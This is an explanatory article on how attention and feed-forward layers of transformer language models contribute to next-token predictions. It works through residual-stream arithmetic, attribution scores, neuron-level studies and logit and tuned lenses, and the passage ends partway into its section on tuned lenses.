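# Which transformer layers matter for next-token prediction: attention and feed-forward contributions across depth

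## How layers add up to a prediction, and what it means for one to matter

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Most of the computation happens in a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose internals researchers often study because it is so small, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer copies and mixes information from earlier in the text. The feed-forward sublayer, which many papers call the MLP or FFN, transforms the result at each point in the text separately.

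Finding out which layers produce a given prediction is hard, even though researchers can inspect every number inside a transformer. This is partly because "which layers matter" has several meanings, which can lead to different answers in practice. Yu (2023), in a post presenting the paper *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers*, asked whether feed-forward layers are more important than attention layers, and whether upper layers are more important than lower ones. Any answer depends on the arithmetic that combines the layers. Yu's example prompt, "The capital of France is", is short enough to follow all the way through, and the correct next word is "Paris".

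### The running sum

The model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-70m, a small model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). The prompt has five tokens: "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. The model then keeps one vector per token position and changes it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Our prompt has five residual streams, and the model predicts the word after "is" from the stream at "is".

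Take the stream at one position as it enters a layer, and call it h. The layer makes two additions:

h′ = h + a

h_next = h′ + m

Here a is the output of the attention sublayer and m is the output of the feed-forward sublayer. The model computes a from a normalised copy of h, and m from a normalised copy of h′. Normalisation rescales the copy to keep each sublayer's inputs in a steady range, and leaves the stream itself unchanged. This design is called pre-normalisation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the same equations for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models it studies.

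The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the additions chain together. After L layers the stream holds

h_final = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where h₀ is the embedding of the token at that position. The final vector is the embedding plus every sublayer's output, with nothing left over. For GPT-2 small that makes 25 vectors, and for GPT-3 it makes 193. No layer can overwrite what an earlier one put there. The most it can do is add the negative of it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward neurons do exactly this kind of clearing up.

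The 25 pieces of the sum depend on each other, so measuring each one separately doesn't settle which layers matter. The model computes a₂ from a stream that already contains a₁ and m₁, so m₁ contributes to the sum directly, as its own term, and indirectly, through its effect on every later term. Most of the disagreement about which layers matter comes from this dependence.

Pythia-70m computes its two sublayers in parallel, so m depends on h rather than h′, while Google's Gemma computes them one after the other. The sum has the same form in both. The equations above don't hold for some newer designs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models in which each sublayer receives a learned, weighted mixture of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs instead of their plain total. According to *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), the motive is that layer 30 of a standard model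 receives only the current total and can't pick out layer 3's contribution, which later additions can obscure. In the newer models, a sublayer's importance would depend on the mixing weights as well as on its output.

### What each sublayer can do that the other cannot

An attention sublayer consists of several heads in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. At the position of "is", each head computes a query vector from the stream at "is", and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at every position up to and including "is". The dot product of the query with each key gives that position's score. The head turns these scores into weights that sum to one, takes the weighted average of the value vectors, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The sublayer's output a is the sum of its heads' outputs. If a head at "is" puts most of its weight on "France", it adds information from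 the stream at "France" to the stream at "is".

Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward sublayer at "is" takes only the vector at "is" as input. Without any attention sublayers, the model would predict from the last token alone, so it would give the same answer after "The capital of France is" as after "My bicycle is" (leaving aside any information about position in the text). Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an output matrix. At best, such a model can learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". This contribution is also present in full-sized models, as the h₀ term of the sum.

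The feed-forward sublayer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. One can think of each number in the middle as a detector with a fixed vector attached. The better the input matches the detector, the more of that vector is added to the stream. Yu's model has 4,096 of these detectors per layer. Because of the nonlinearity, a detector can respond to a combination of things much more strongly than to either alone. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one stream, and a feed-forward sublayer then turns the pair into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. An attention head applies no such nonlinear function to the content it copies, so once its attention weights are fixed, its output is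 a linear function of the vectors it draws on.

On prompts like ours, GPT-2 small roughly uses attention to bring "France" over to "is" and a feed-forward sublayer to turn "France" into "Paris". Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced prompts of this type and found attention heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0, so near the top) that carry the country's name to the last position. The feed-forward sublayer of layer 10 then shifts the residual stream towards the capital. One of those heads also partly converts the country's name into the capital as it carries it, so attention can hold some of the knowledge as well as move it.

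### From the final vector to a probability

After the last layer the model normalises the stream at "is" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. Write u_w for the unembedding vector of token w. In the common form of normalisation, the model divides the stream by a single number s, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies by learned constants that one can fold into u_w. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

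logit(w) = (1/s) × (h₀·u_w + a₁·u_w + m₁·u_w + … + a_L·u_w + m_L·u_w)

Every sublayer therefore makes its own contribution, positive or negative, to the score for "Paris". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this split to explain why a model prefers one word to another. The factor 1/s depends on the whole final vector, so removing one large contribution changes s and with it the weight of all the others. The contributions add up exactly only if s keeps its value from the original run, and researchers usually hold it there.

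The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(w) = exp(logit(w)) / Σ exp(logit(v)), summing over every token v

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Yu gives the example of a three-token vocabulary with logits 1, 2 and 3, which give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a sublayer instead adds 1, 4 and 5 respectively, the third token's probability rises to 0.878. If it adds 4, 1 and 5, that probability rises to 0.946, even though the third token's logit increased by the same amount. A sublayer can also raise the probability of "Paris" without changing its logit, by lowering the logit of "London".

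For the same reason, it is risky to judge a sublayer by the words its output would predict alone. When Lv and colleagues put only the output of that layer-10 feed-forward sublayer through the unembedding, both the country and the capital got a probability of zero. Yet adding this output to the stream moves the capital ahead of the country, which had been leading. Yu's log-probability score avoids this particular problem because it measures how much a token's log probability rises when the model adds a sublayer's output to the stream.

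### Three ways to matter

This account of logits suggests one meaning of "matters", a sublayer's direct effect, which is the change in the final logits when we change that sublayer's output and keep every other sublayer's output as it was in the original run. With s held fixed, this effect comes only from the sublayer's own term in the sum.

A sublayer's total effect is the change in the logits when we change its output and let everything after it recompute. It includes the direct effect and the indirect effect, which comes from changing what later sublayers compute. Ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with zero or an average, measures total effects. So does basic activation patching, which replaces the output with a vector from another run of the model.

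A toy model shows how much the two can differ. It has two layers and a two-word vocabulary, "Paris" and "London", and s is fixed at 1. In layer 1, the feed-forward sublayer adds a tag to the stream at the position of "France". In layer 2, an attention head copies the tag to the position of "is", which adds 4 to the logit of "Paris". Everything else in the stream at "is" contributes 1 to the logit of "Paris" and 0 to the logit of "London". The logits are then 5 and 0, so "Paris" gets a probability of 0.993.

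If we delete the tag but keep layer 2's output as it was, the logit of "Paris" is still 5, so the layer-1 sublayer has a direct effect of zero. This is because the stream at "France" never reaches the unembedding when the model predicts the word after "is". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that only components at the same token position as the prediction can have a direct effect on it. (A sublayer at "is" could also have a direct effect of zero, if it added something that later sublayers respond to and the unembedding ignores.) If we delete the tag and let layer 2 recompute, the attention head has nothing to copy, and the logit falls from 5 to 1. The total effect of the layer-1 sublayer is therefore 4 logits, all of it indirect.

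The attention head in layer 2 has all of the direct effect and the feed-forward sublayer in layer 1 has none, but each has a total effect of 4 logits. Those total effects add up to 8 logits for a contribution of only 4, so total effects do not divide a prediction into shares the way direct effects do. Real models have many sublayers like the one in layer 1. In a model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect.

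Whether the rest of the model can do without the component depends on how performance is measured. In the toy model, losing the tag cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.993 to 0.731. This drop would show up in a test based on log probability but not in one that only checks whether the top answer is right.

A component's total effect also depends on what else is in the model. Suppose layer 2 had a feed-forward sublayer that added 4 to the "Paris" logit whenever the attention head didn't. Removing the head would then leave the logit at 5, so the head's total effect would be zero even though its direct effect is still 4. Removing only the feed-forward sublayer would also change nothing, since it adds nothing while the head is present. Removing both would lower the logit to 1. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024)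 measures it as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. For the attention head, that is 0 − (−4), or 4 logits of repair. A harmless removal is therefore weak evidence that a component contributed nothing, since it may have contributed a lot in the intact model.

### Claims about depth

Many arguments about layers concern depth bands, which are runs of neighbouring layers that supposedly share a function. One claim is that middle feed-forward sublayers store facts, such as the capital of France, in their weights. Another is that the last layers use the information gathered by earlier ones to predict the next word. A third is that the deeper layers contribute very little, and that many of them could be removed from a model with little effect on its performance.

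Researchers hold versions of all these claims. *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on detecting false statements in generated text, treats it as established that feed-forward layers store knowledge, though it does not limit this to the middle layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the current prediction. They cite earlier work that removed half of a model's layers without much harm to its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, though its performance on mathematics suffered more. The claims about the last layers and about idle deeper layers can both be true, despite seeming to contradict each other, if the first is about direct effects and the second is about which layers can be removed without much harm.

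## Scoring each sublayer by how much it raises the token's log probability

The final vector is a running total, so we can watch a prediction form by stopping the sum early. After each sublayer's addition, we put the partial total through the unembedding to see how likely "Paris" would be if the model ended there. If "Paris" has become more likely, we credit that sublayer with the increase. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a score in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers* and used it to compare a model's sublayers.

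### The score and its sum

Write x for the residual stream just before a sublayer makes its addition, v for the sublayer's output, and w for the token we care about. The log-probability score is

C(v) = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

where p(w | x) is the probability w would get if the model put x straight through the unembedding and the softmax. The logarithm is natural, so a score of 0.69 means that the sublayer doubled the token's probability, and −0.69 means that it halved it. In the earlier notation, x is h for an attention sublayer and h′ for a feed-forward one.

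The scores have a convenient sum. One sublayer's x + v is the next sublayer's x, so when we add up all the scores, every intermediate log probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends survive:

C(a₁) + C(m₁) + … + C(a_L) + C(m_L) = log p(w | h_final) − log p(w | h₀)

The scores therefore add up to the total rise in the token's log probability, from the prediction based on the embedding of "is" alone to the model's final prediction. If the model ends up confident in a token that looked unlikely at the start, this total must be large and positive whatever the layers are doing, so the experiment can only show how much each sublayer contributes to it.

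It helps to write the score in terms of logits. If Z(x) is the sum of exp(x·u_k) over every token k, then log p(w | x) = x·u_w − log Z(x), and

C(v) = v·u_w − log Σ p(k | x) exp(v·u_k)

The first term is what the sublayer adds to the logit of w. The second is a kind of average of what it adds to every token's logit, weighted by how probable each token already is. The score is high if the sublayer raises w's logit by more than it raises the logits of the most probable tokens, and zero if it raises every logit equally. In the three-token example from the previous section, two additions each raise the third token's logit by 5. Their scores are 0.28 and 0.35, and the second is higher because it adds less to the logit of the most probable competing token.

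Yu and colleagues use the rise in log probability because they consider the rise in probability, a simpler score, unfair to lower layers. When the model has only the embedding of "is", the probability of "Paris" is tiny, and an addition that multiplies it by ten still leaves it tiny. They point to an earlier observation that predictions form in two steps: the right token first rises in the ranking while its probability hardly changes, and then its probability increases sharply. A score based on probability would miss the first step. They also note that the model's training loss uses log probability.

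### An average over 1,000 sentences

Yu sampled 1,000 random sentences and computed the log probability of the predicted token in a 16-layer model, at the embedding and after each of the 32 sublayers. On average, the log probability rises steeply through the lower layers and more slowly through the upper ones. Yu concluded that all the attention and feed-forward sublayers are useful, in both lower and upper layers.

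The paper gives this result as a curve, without numbers for individual sublayers or confidence intervals, so we can't tell whether a small rise near the top is distinguishable from zero. We also can't tell how often a sublayer lowers the token's log probability, since one that lowers it on 400 sentences and raises it on 600 could easily have a positive average. Some rise is guaranteed whenever the token's log probability increases overall, because the scores must then have a positive sum. The curve is informative because it shows that the rise is spread over the whole depth, with no long flat stretch.

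Using the same sentences, Yu scored each feed-forward neuron separately (a neuron is one of the detectors described earlier, together with its fixed vector) and counted how many raised the predicted token's log probability and how many lowered it. Both groups were larger in the lower layers. The ten most helpful neurons never accounted for more than 35% of a sublayer's contribution, so the effect was fairly spread out within sublayers too. It was more concentrated in the upper layers, although Yu suspects this is mainly because fewer neurons contributed there.

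Yu also tested the score as a way of finding important neurons, using it to pick the ten at each layer that would most increase the predicted token's probability. The log-probability score did better than choosing neurons by how active they were, by activity times the length of their output vector, or by how highly their vector ranked the token. This is an easy test, since the score is nearly the same quantity as the target, a rise in probability. It does show that a neuron's activity alone, or its vector's ranking of the token alone, is a worse guide to what happens when the model adds its output to the stream.

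### The same push at four depths

This example shows how much the choice of a logarithm affects the answer. Suppose four consecutive sublayers each add exactly 2 to the logit of "Paris", raising it from −6 to +2. For simplicity, let the exponentials of the competing logits sum to 1 throughout, so that the probability of "Paris" is exp(l) / (exp(l) + 1), where l is its logit.

| Sublayer | Logit of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" | Rise in probability | Log-probability score |
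|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.016 | 1.98 |
| 2 | −4 to −2 | 0.018 to 0.119 | 0.101 | 1.89 |
| 3 | −2 to 0 | 0.119 to 0.500 | 0.381 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 0.500 to 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.57 |

All four sublayers raised the token's logit by the same amount, but the last two get 87% of the credit on the probability scale, while the first two get 66% on the log scale. If the other tokens' logits stay fixed, a small increase in the token's logit raises its probability by p(1 − p) per unit, which is largest when p is one half. It raises the log probability by 1 − p per unit, which is close to 1 while the token is unlikely and close to 0 once p is near 1. Scoring by log probability therefore gives the early sublayers about equal credit, and gives less to any sublayer that acts when the token is already almost certain.

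Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a real model, Llama-7B. For each sentence, they divided the straight line from the embedding to the final vector into 60 equal steps and computed the right token's probability at each one. Every step adds the same vector, so the steps differ only in their position. On average, the log probability rose in a nearly straight line for the first 40 steps and then more slowly, while most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. When they scored neurons by the rise in probability, those from the very deepest layers ranked highest. When they used log probability instead, neurons from somewhat earlier layers ranked highest. They kept the log score because it gave the best results in their experiments, and left it to future work to find a method that fully accounts for the deepest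 layers' contribution.

The curve over 1,000 sentences climbs steeply through the lower layers and slowly through the upper ones. Sixteen equally helpful layers would produce the same shape on a log scale, so the shape doesn't show that lower layers contribute more.

### Direct logit attribution

One way to avoid the problem is to score sublayers by logits, without applying the softmax. Direct logit attribution credits each sublayer with v·u_w, the amount it adds to the token's final logit. Because these amounts add, a sublayer's credit doesn't depend on what came before it. In the four-step example each sublayer gets 2, which seems the fairest answer. Ferrando and colleagues start from this split of the logit, which the previous section described.

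Direct logit attribution ignores the logits of competing tokens. Suppose the only plausible words are "Paris" and "London", and "Paris" starts 4 logits behind. One sublayer adds 4 to "Paris", and another subtracts 4 from "London". Each closes the gap, but direct logit attribution for "Paris" gives the first sublayer a score of 4 and the second a score of 0. The method would also credit a sublayer that raised every logit equally.

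Comparing two tokens fixes this. Contrastive logit attribution measures how much a sublayer adds to the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "London", and both sublayers in the example score 4. Subtracting the log-probability score for "London" from the score for "Paris" gives the same measure, because the second term in the formula for C(v) is the same for both tokens and cancels, leaving v·u_Paris − v·u_London. This difference has none of the log scale's bias towards early layers.

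Ferrando and colleagues applied the contrastive split to sentences where grammar or context determines the right word. One test uses sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the model should prefer "Evelyn" to "Lee". In GPT-2 small, the large attention contributions came from layers 10 and 11, near the top, where some heads raised the right name's score and others lowered it. Attention in the same model also contributed more towards the last layers on verb agreement, such as choosing between "has" and "have". In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they saw large updates in layers 28, 35 and 40 on one type of agreement. They traced part of the grammar to single feed-forward neurons, such as one that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that".

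These results make the upper layers look more important than Yu's curve does, and the contrast may be part of the reason. Predicting "has" involves favouring verbs over other words, and forms of "have" over other verbs. Both steps raise the scores of "has" and "have" together, so their effects cancel when we subtract one score from the other. If earlier layers do this general narrowing, contrasting two such similar tokens will hide it, while contrasting "has" with "banana" would show it. Contrastive attribution therefore measures something narrower than the log-probability score does, and the result depends on which alternative token we choose. Ferrando and colleagues recommend it as a debugging tool, for use alongside other methods.

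### "Paris" against "London" and "Bordeaux"

Yu's case study of "The capital of France is" shows how much the result can depend on which alternative "Paris" is compared with. The sublayers that favored "Paris" over "London", another capital, were the attention sublayers of layers 12 to 15 (the top four, counting from 0). Those that favored "Paris" over "Bordeaux", another French city, were mainly the feed-forward sublayers of layers 11 to 13. So in this one prompt, attention did most to determine the country, while the kind of city depended mostly on the feed-forward sublayers.

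The attention contributions that separated "Paris" from "London" all came from the position of "France". To find which earlier outputs those attention sublayers relied on, Yu subtracted one vector at a time from their input. Almost every earlier sublayer had some effect when the attention weights could change, but when the weights were frozen, the original embedding of "France" mattered far more than anything else. This suggests that the earlier sublayers mostly help determine which positions the heads attend to, and that the attention sublayer's own matrices can extract "Paris" from the original embedding of "France".

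The feed-forward neurons were less specific. Of the examples Yu and colleagues list, the neuron with the highest score for "Paris" has a vector that ranks the South Korean city "Taegu" first in the vocabulary, "London" second and "Paris" 53rd. It raises the log probability of city names in general. Another neuron has a vector that favours years such as 1852 and 1870, and words like "annexed". It adds little to the log probability of "Paris", with a score of 0.076, but it helps to separate "Paris" from "Bordeaux", which it ranks more than 15,000 places lower. Yu and colleagues say they can't tell whether this neuron has a real role in such sentences or just happened to be useful in this one.

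These results come from one sentence in one model. The model's prediction of "Paris" was the sum of partial contributions from several sublayers, and no single neuron in the list seems to encode the whole fact that Paris is the capital of France. This does rule out the simplest explanation, that such a fact is stored in one place.

### Facts in GPT-2 large and Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou then applied the log-probability score to 1,350 factual prompts for GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, and 3,141 for Llama-7B, which has 32. Each answer is a language, capital, country, colour, number or month.

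Whether attention or feed-forward sublayers contributed more depended on the type of token being predicted. For numbers, Llama-7B's feed-forward scores sum to 5.60 and its attention scores to 2.22. These add up to 7.82, so the right number typically becomes about 2,500 times more likely between the embedding and the output. In GPT-2 large, the totals for numbers are 4.70 for feed-forward and 2.75 for attention. For languages, Llama's feed-forward total is only 1.74.

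To see how these totals arise, Yu and Ananiadou scored every neuron in Llama-7B separately. They also split attention heads into neurons, treating each coordinate of a head's value vector as a unit with its own output vector. The table gives the sum of the scores over all neurons and over only those with positive scores.

| Type of answer | Attention, all neurons | Attention, positive only | Feed-forward, all neurons | Feed-forward, positive only |
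|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 6.7 | 30.5 | 2.5 | 77.4 |
| Capitals | 5.5 | 29.4 | 5.1 | 77.6 |
| Countries | 6.9 | 30.5 | 3.6 | 69.8 |
| Colours | 4.0 | 32.0 | 4.9 | 90.6 |
| Numbers | 2.4 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 71.6 |
| Months | 5.4 | 29.2 | 2.8 | 69.1 |

Attention sublayers score clearly higher for languages, countries and months, feed-forward sublayers score clearly higher for numbers, and the two are close for capitals and colours. I doubt that any general statement about which kind of sublayer matters more would fit every category in this table.

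The columns for positive neurons show a great deal of cancellation. For languages, the helpful feed-forward neurons add 77.4 and the unhelpful ones subtract 74.9, leaving 2.5. Most of both totals probably comes from neurons that have little to do with languages. Llama-7B has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons, each writing a vector that slightly raises or lowers the log probability of almost any given token, and tens of thousands of these small effects can add up to 77. A feed-forward sublayer can therefore have a small score even when its neurons have large total effects in both directions.

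Neuron scores also don't add up exactly to sublayer scores. For languages, the feed-forward neuron scores sum to 2.5, while the sublayer scores sum to 1.74. In the 2023 paper, Yu and colleagues compared the sum of several neurons' individual scores with the score of those neurons combined, and found a roughly linear relationship. That is good enough for ranking neurons, but here the neuron total exceeds the sublayer total by more than 40%.

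In both models, the ten highest-scoring sublayers for every type of answer were in the upper half of the layers. The shallowest was in layer 19 in GPT-2 large and layer 16 in Llama-7B. Related types of answer shared high-scoring sublayers. For languages, capitals and countries, the attention sublayer scored highest in layer 26 of GPT-2 large and layer 23 of Llama-7B. For numbers, eight of the top ten sublayers in each model were feed-forward.

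A score only describes the stream, so Yu and Ananiadou checked it by intervening. For each type of answer, they set the top 1% of attention heads to zero, which meant 7 heads in GPT-2 large and 10 in Llama-7B. They then measured the drop in the right answer's probability and in its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is always the model's first choice and 0.5 if it is always the second. In GPT-2 the probability fell by 53.3% and the reciprocal rank by 44.5%. In Llama they fell by 48.2% and 32.8%. On unrelated types of knowledge, the same intervention lowered the probability by less than 10% in both models, which shows that the heads are fairly specific to their subject.

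They also removed the 200 attention neurons and 100 feed-forward neurons with the highest scores for each sentence. The probability of the right answer fell by more than 99% in both models, while removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. This is a large effect for 300 neurons, though the test selects them using the sentence and its right answer. The result shows that the score finds neurons the prediction depends on, but those neurons may depend on many others.

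### How every layer can help while ten deep sublayers lead

The two studies seem to disagree partly because they report different things. In the first, the whole depth of the model contributes, and the rise is steepest in the lower layers. In the second, the top ten sublayers are all deep, but Llama-7B has 64 sublayers, and the other 54 could all have positive scores. Yu's curve doesn't show which sublayers score highest.

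The choice of text probably explains much of the rest. Random sentences contain many tokens that a model can guess from the last word or two, like the second half of a name or the "of" in "because of". Lower layers can make these tokens likely without any information about the subject. The answer to a factual prompt such as ours depends on a specific earlier word, "France", and on what the model has learned about it. Lv and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, heads near the top carry the country to the last position on prompts like this. Until that happens, the stream at "is" contains little that would favour "Paris" over any other capital.

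The two studies differed in their models as well as their text. But a result from the 16-layer model alone hints that the text affects which layers score highest. On "The capital of France is", most of the highest-scoring feed-forward neurons were in layers 11 to 13, even though the average over random sentences rose most steeply in the lower layers. This evidence is limited because it comes from one sentence and compares individual neurons with whole sublayers. A stronger test would run both kinds of text through one model and report the score of every sublayer with its spread.

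### Neurons that help by waking other neurons

The score also misses indirect contributions. Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways a neuron can help predict the right token. It can act as a "value", adding a vector that makes the token more likely, or as a "query", adding a vector that makes a later neuron more active, which in turn makes the token more likely. The log-probability score detects only the first kind of help, so it measures something close to what the previous section called a direct effect.

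They find the queries by using the fact that the stream is a sum. A feed-forward neuron becomes active when its input vector has a large dot product with the normalised stream, and this dot product splits into one part for each earlier output in the stream. They can therefore divide a neuron's score among the outputs that activated it, in proportion to their parts. If a neuron has a score of 5 and an activity of 3, of which 2 comes from the embedding and 1 from the first attention sublayer, the embedding gets 3.33 of the score and the attention sublayer gets 1.67. Normalisation makes this split inexact, but they found that the dot product with the raw stream tracks the normalised one closely enough to be usable.

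On "The capital of France is", the neurons that contributed most as values were mainly in layers 11 to 13 of the 16-layer model, and those that contributed most as queries were mainly in layers 0 to 3. Some neurons did both. Of the ten most helpful and ten most unhelpful neurons in layer 0, about 80% were also among the strongest queries for some later layer, compared with 25% in layer 14. Including the unhelpful neurons is important because a neuron whose own vector makes "Paris" less likely can get a negative score and still help "Paris" overall by activating neurons in later layers.

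Yu and Ananiadou also looked for query neurons in the larger models. The feed-forward value neurons got much of their activation from attention sublayers in the middle and upper-middle layers, such as layers 17, 19, 22 and 26 of GPT-2 large. Several of these sublayers also scored highly, so they contributed to the answer both directly and indirectly. The attention value neurons depended mostly on feed-forward neurons in the shallow and middle layers. In both models, the number of feed-forward neurons that acted only as queries began to fall about 60% of the way up.

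Removing the 1,000 most important shallow query neurons for each sentence lowered the probability of the right answer by 95% in both models, and its reciprocal rank by 92% in GPT-2 and 87% in Llama. Removing 1,000 random neurons lowered these measures by only about 1%. The factual predictions therefore depend heavily on neurons in shallow layers, even though no shallow layer appears in the top-ten lists.

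I think this result is broadly right, but the random control is weak. The method picks neurons whose outputs have large dot products with later neurons, so it will tend to pick neurons with large outputs. Removing a thousand large outputs from the lower layers might ruin any prediction, factual or not, because the layers above would receive an unusual residual stream. Random neurons mostly have small or zero outputs on a given sentence, so removing them is a poor test of this possibility. A better control would remove neurons that the method had not picked but whose outputs were just as large, or would check whether the query neurons for capitals are also needed for months. There is some indirect evidence on the second point, since few query neurons recur across sentences of the same type. On average, only 15.7% of the top 300 in GPT-2 and 5.2% in Llama ranked in the top 300 for more than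 half the sentences. Value neurons were more consistent, at 27.6% and 14.1%. So the bulk of the method's list is not the same large neurons every time.

Value neurons are also easier to interpret than query neurons. When Yu and Ananiadou applied the unembedding to the vector of a value neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2, the top words were Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and other countries. Only a few query neurons had top words related to the answers, such as one in layer 7 of Llama-7B that gave Belgium, Ireland and Vienna. Most showed no readable pattern, as we should expect if a query neuron's output is used by later neurons rather than directly by the unembedding. Activation patching is more commonly used to trace such indirect effects, since it lets the later layers respond to a change.

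### Order, normalisation and early readings

Besides missing indirect effects, the score depends on some choices that can change its answers.

A vector's score depends on the order in which we add the vectors, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. In the example where "Paris" starts 4 logits behind "London", one sublayer adds 4 to "Paris" and the other takes 4 from "London". Whichever sublayer comes first raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.018 to 0.5 and scores 3.33, while the other raises it from 0.5 to 0.982 and scores only 0.67. One can defend using the model's own order because the stream really develops that way. But if the question is how much each vector contributes to the final sum, the order is arbitrary, because the sum is the same in any order.

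A possible remedy is to average each sublayer's score over all the orders, which gives what game theorists call its Shapley value. In the example with four equal pushes, every sublayer would get 1.47. With 32 sublayers there are too many orders to try, so one would have to sample them at random. Most of the partial sums would also never occur in the model, such as those that include the outputs of the top layers without those of the bottom ones.

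Normalisation causes a different problem. The equations of Yu and colleagues apply the unembedding directly to the stream, as do the basic equations of Ferrando and colleagues. GPT-2 and Llama normalise the stream first, so anyone applying the score to them has to decide how to handle the partial sums. If we normalise each partial sum by its own size, even an irrelevant vector can get a nonzero score. Suppose "Paris" is 4 logits behind "London", and a sublayer adds a vector that is unrelated to either word but doubles the length of the stream. Normalisation then halves the gap to 2 logits. The probability of "Paris" rises from 0.018 to 0.119, and the sublayer scores 1.89. If "Paris" had been 4 logits ahead, the same vector would have scored −0.11. The vector flattens the distribution, which raises the probability of any token that is behind and lowers the probability of any token that is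 ahead.

The alternative is to divide every partial sum by the final stream's size, as researchers usually do for direct logit attribution. The irrelevant vector then correctly scores zero. But if the early stream is much smaller than the final one, this shrinks all its logits towards zero and spreads the probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every token would start near a log probability of −10.8. This baseline is sensible, but switching to it changes how much credit the first few sublayers get.

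The last difficulty, perhaps the most serious for claims about lower layers, is that the score applies the unembedding to every partial sum, while in training the model applies it only to the final stream. Early layers therefore don't have to store information in a form that the unembedding can decode. If a layer near the bottom records that the answer is a French city, and a layer near the top converts this into a form the unembedding can decode, the score attributes the whole gain to the upper layer.

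The error can also go the other way. Yu and colleagues use each word's embedding as its unembedding vector, so the stream at "is" begins as the embedding of "is" (plus information about position), which is likely to resemble the unembedding vector for "is" more than any other. The first reading may therefore show "is" as the most likely next word. Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 0.99. A sublayer that only removed this prediction would make every other token in the vocabulary 100 times more likely, and would score 4.6 for "Paris" without adding any information about France, capitals or cities. Some of the steep early climb in Yu's average could come from this kind of removal. Measuring how much requires a way of reading the early stream that accounts for its form, which is the purpose of trained lenses.

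## Reading the prediction at each depth with trained lenses

The log-probability score compares two readings of an unfinished residual stream, so it's only as reliable as the readings. Researchers call such a reading a logit lens. For a stream h and unembedding U, with the model's final normalisation included, it is

LogitLens(h) = U · Norm(h)

The method was first tried in 2020 on GPT-2, where it works reasonably well. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL the beginnings of 330 English idioms and read the residual stream after each of its 48 layers. The median loss on the correct last word (its negative log probability) fell at nearly every layer, even on idioms the model got wrong. Yu and colleagues' curve has a similar shape, although it comes from a different model and random sentences.

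The logit lens works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often just the input token, so the lens would predict another "is" after "The capital of France is". The lens also systematically favours some tokens. When Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's average output, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

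These failures have two main causes. First, the average output of later layers isn't zero, so the model can come to rely on it as a constant, which the logit lens leaves out. Second, the stream can hold the same information along different directions at different depths, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift.

### Learning a correction for each layer

A trained lens, or tuned lens, adds a correction for both problems:

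TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The vector can stand in for the missing constant, and the matrix can turn the directions used at that layer into the directions used at the end. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only A and b, to minimise the average divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution:

KL(p_final ‖ p_lens) = Σ p_final(v) × log(p_final(v) / p_lens(v)), summing over every token v

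The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model's final distribution gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, and the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.28 bits.

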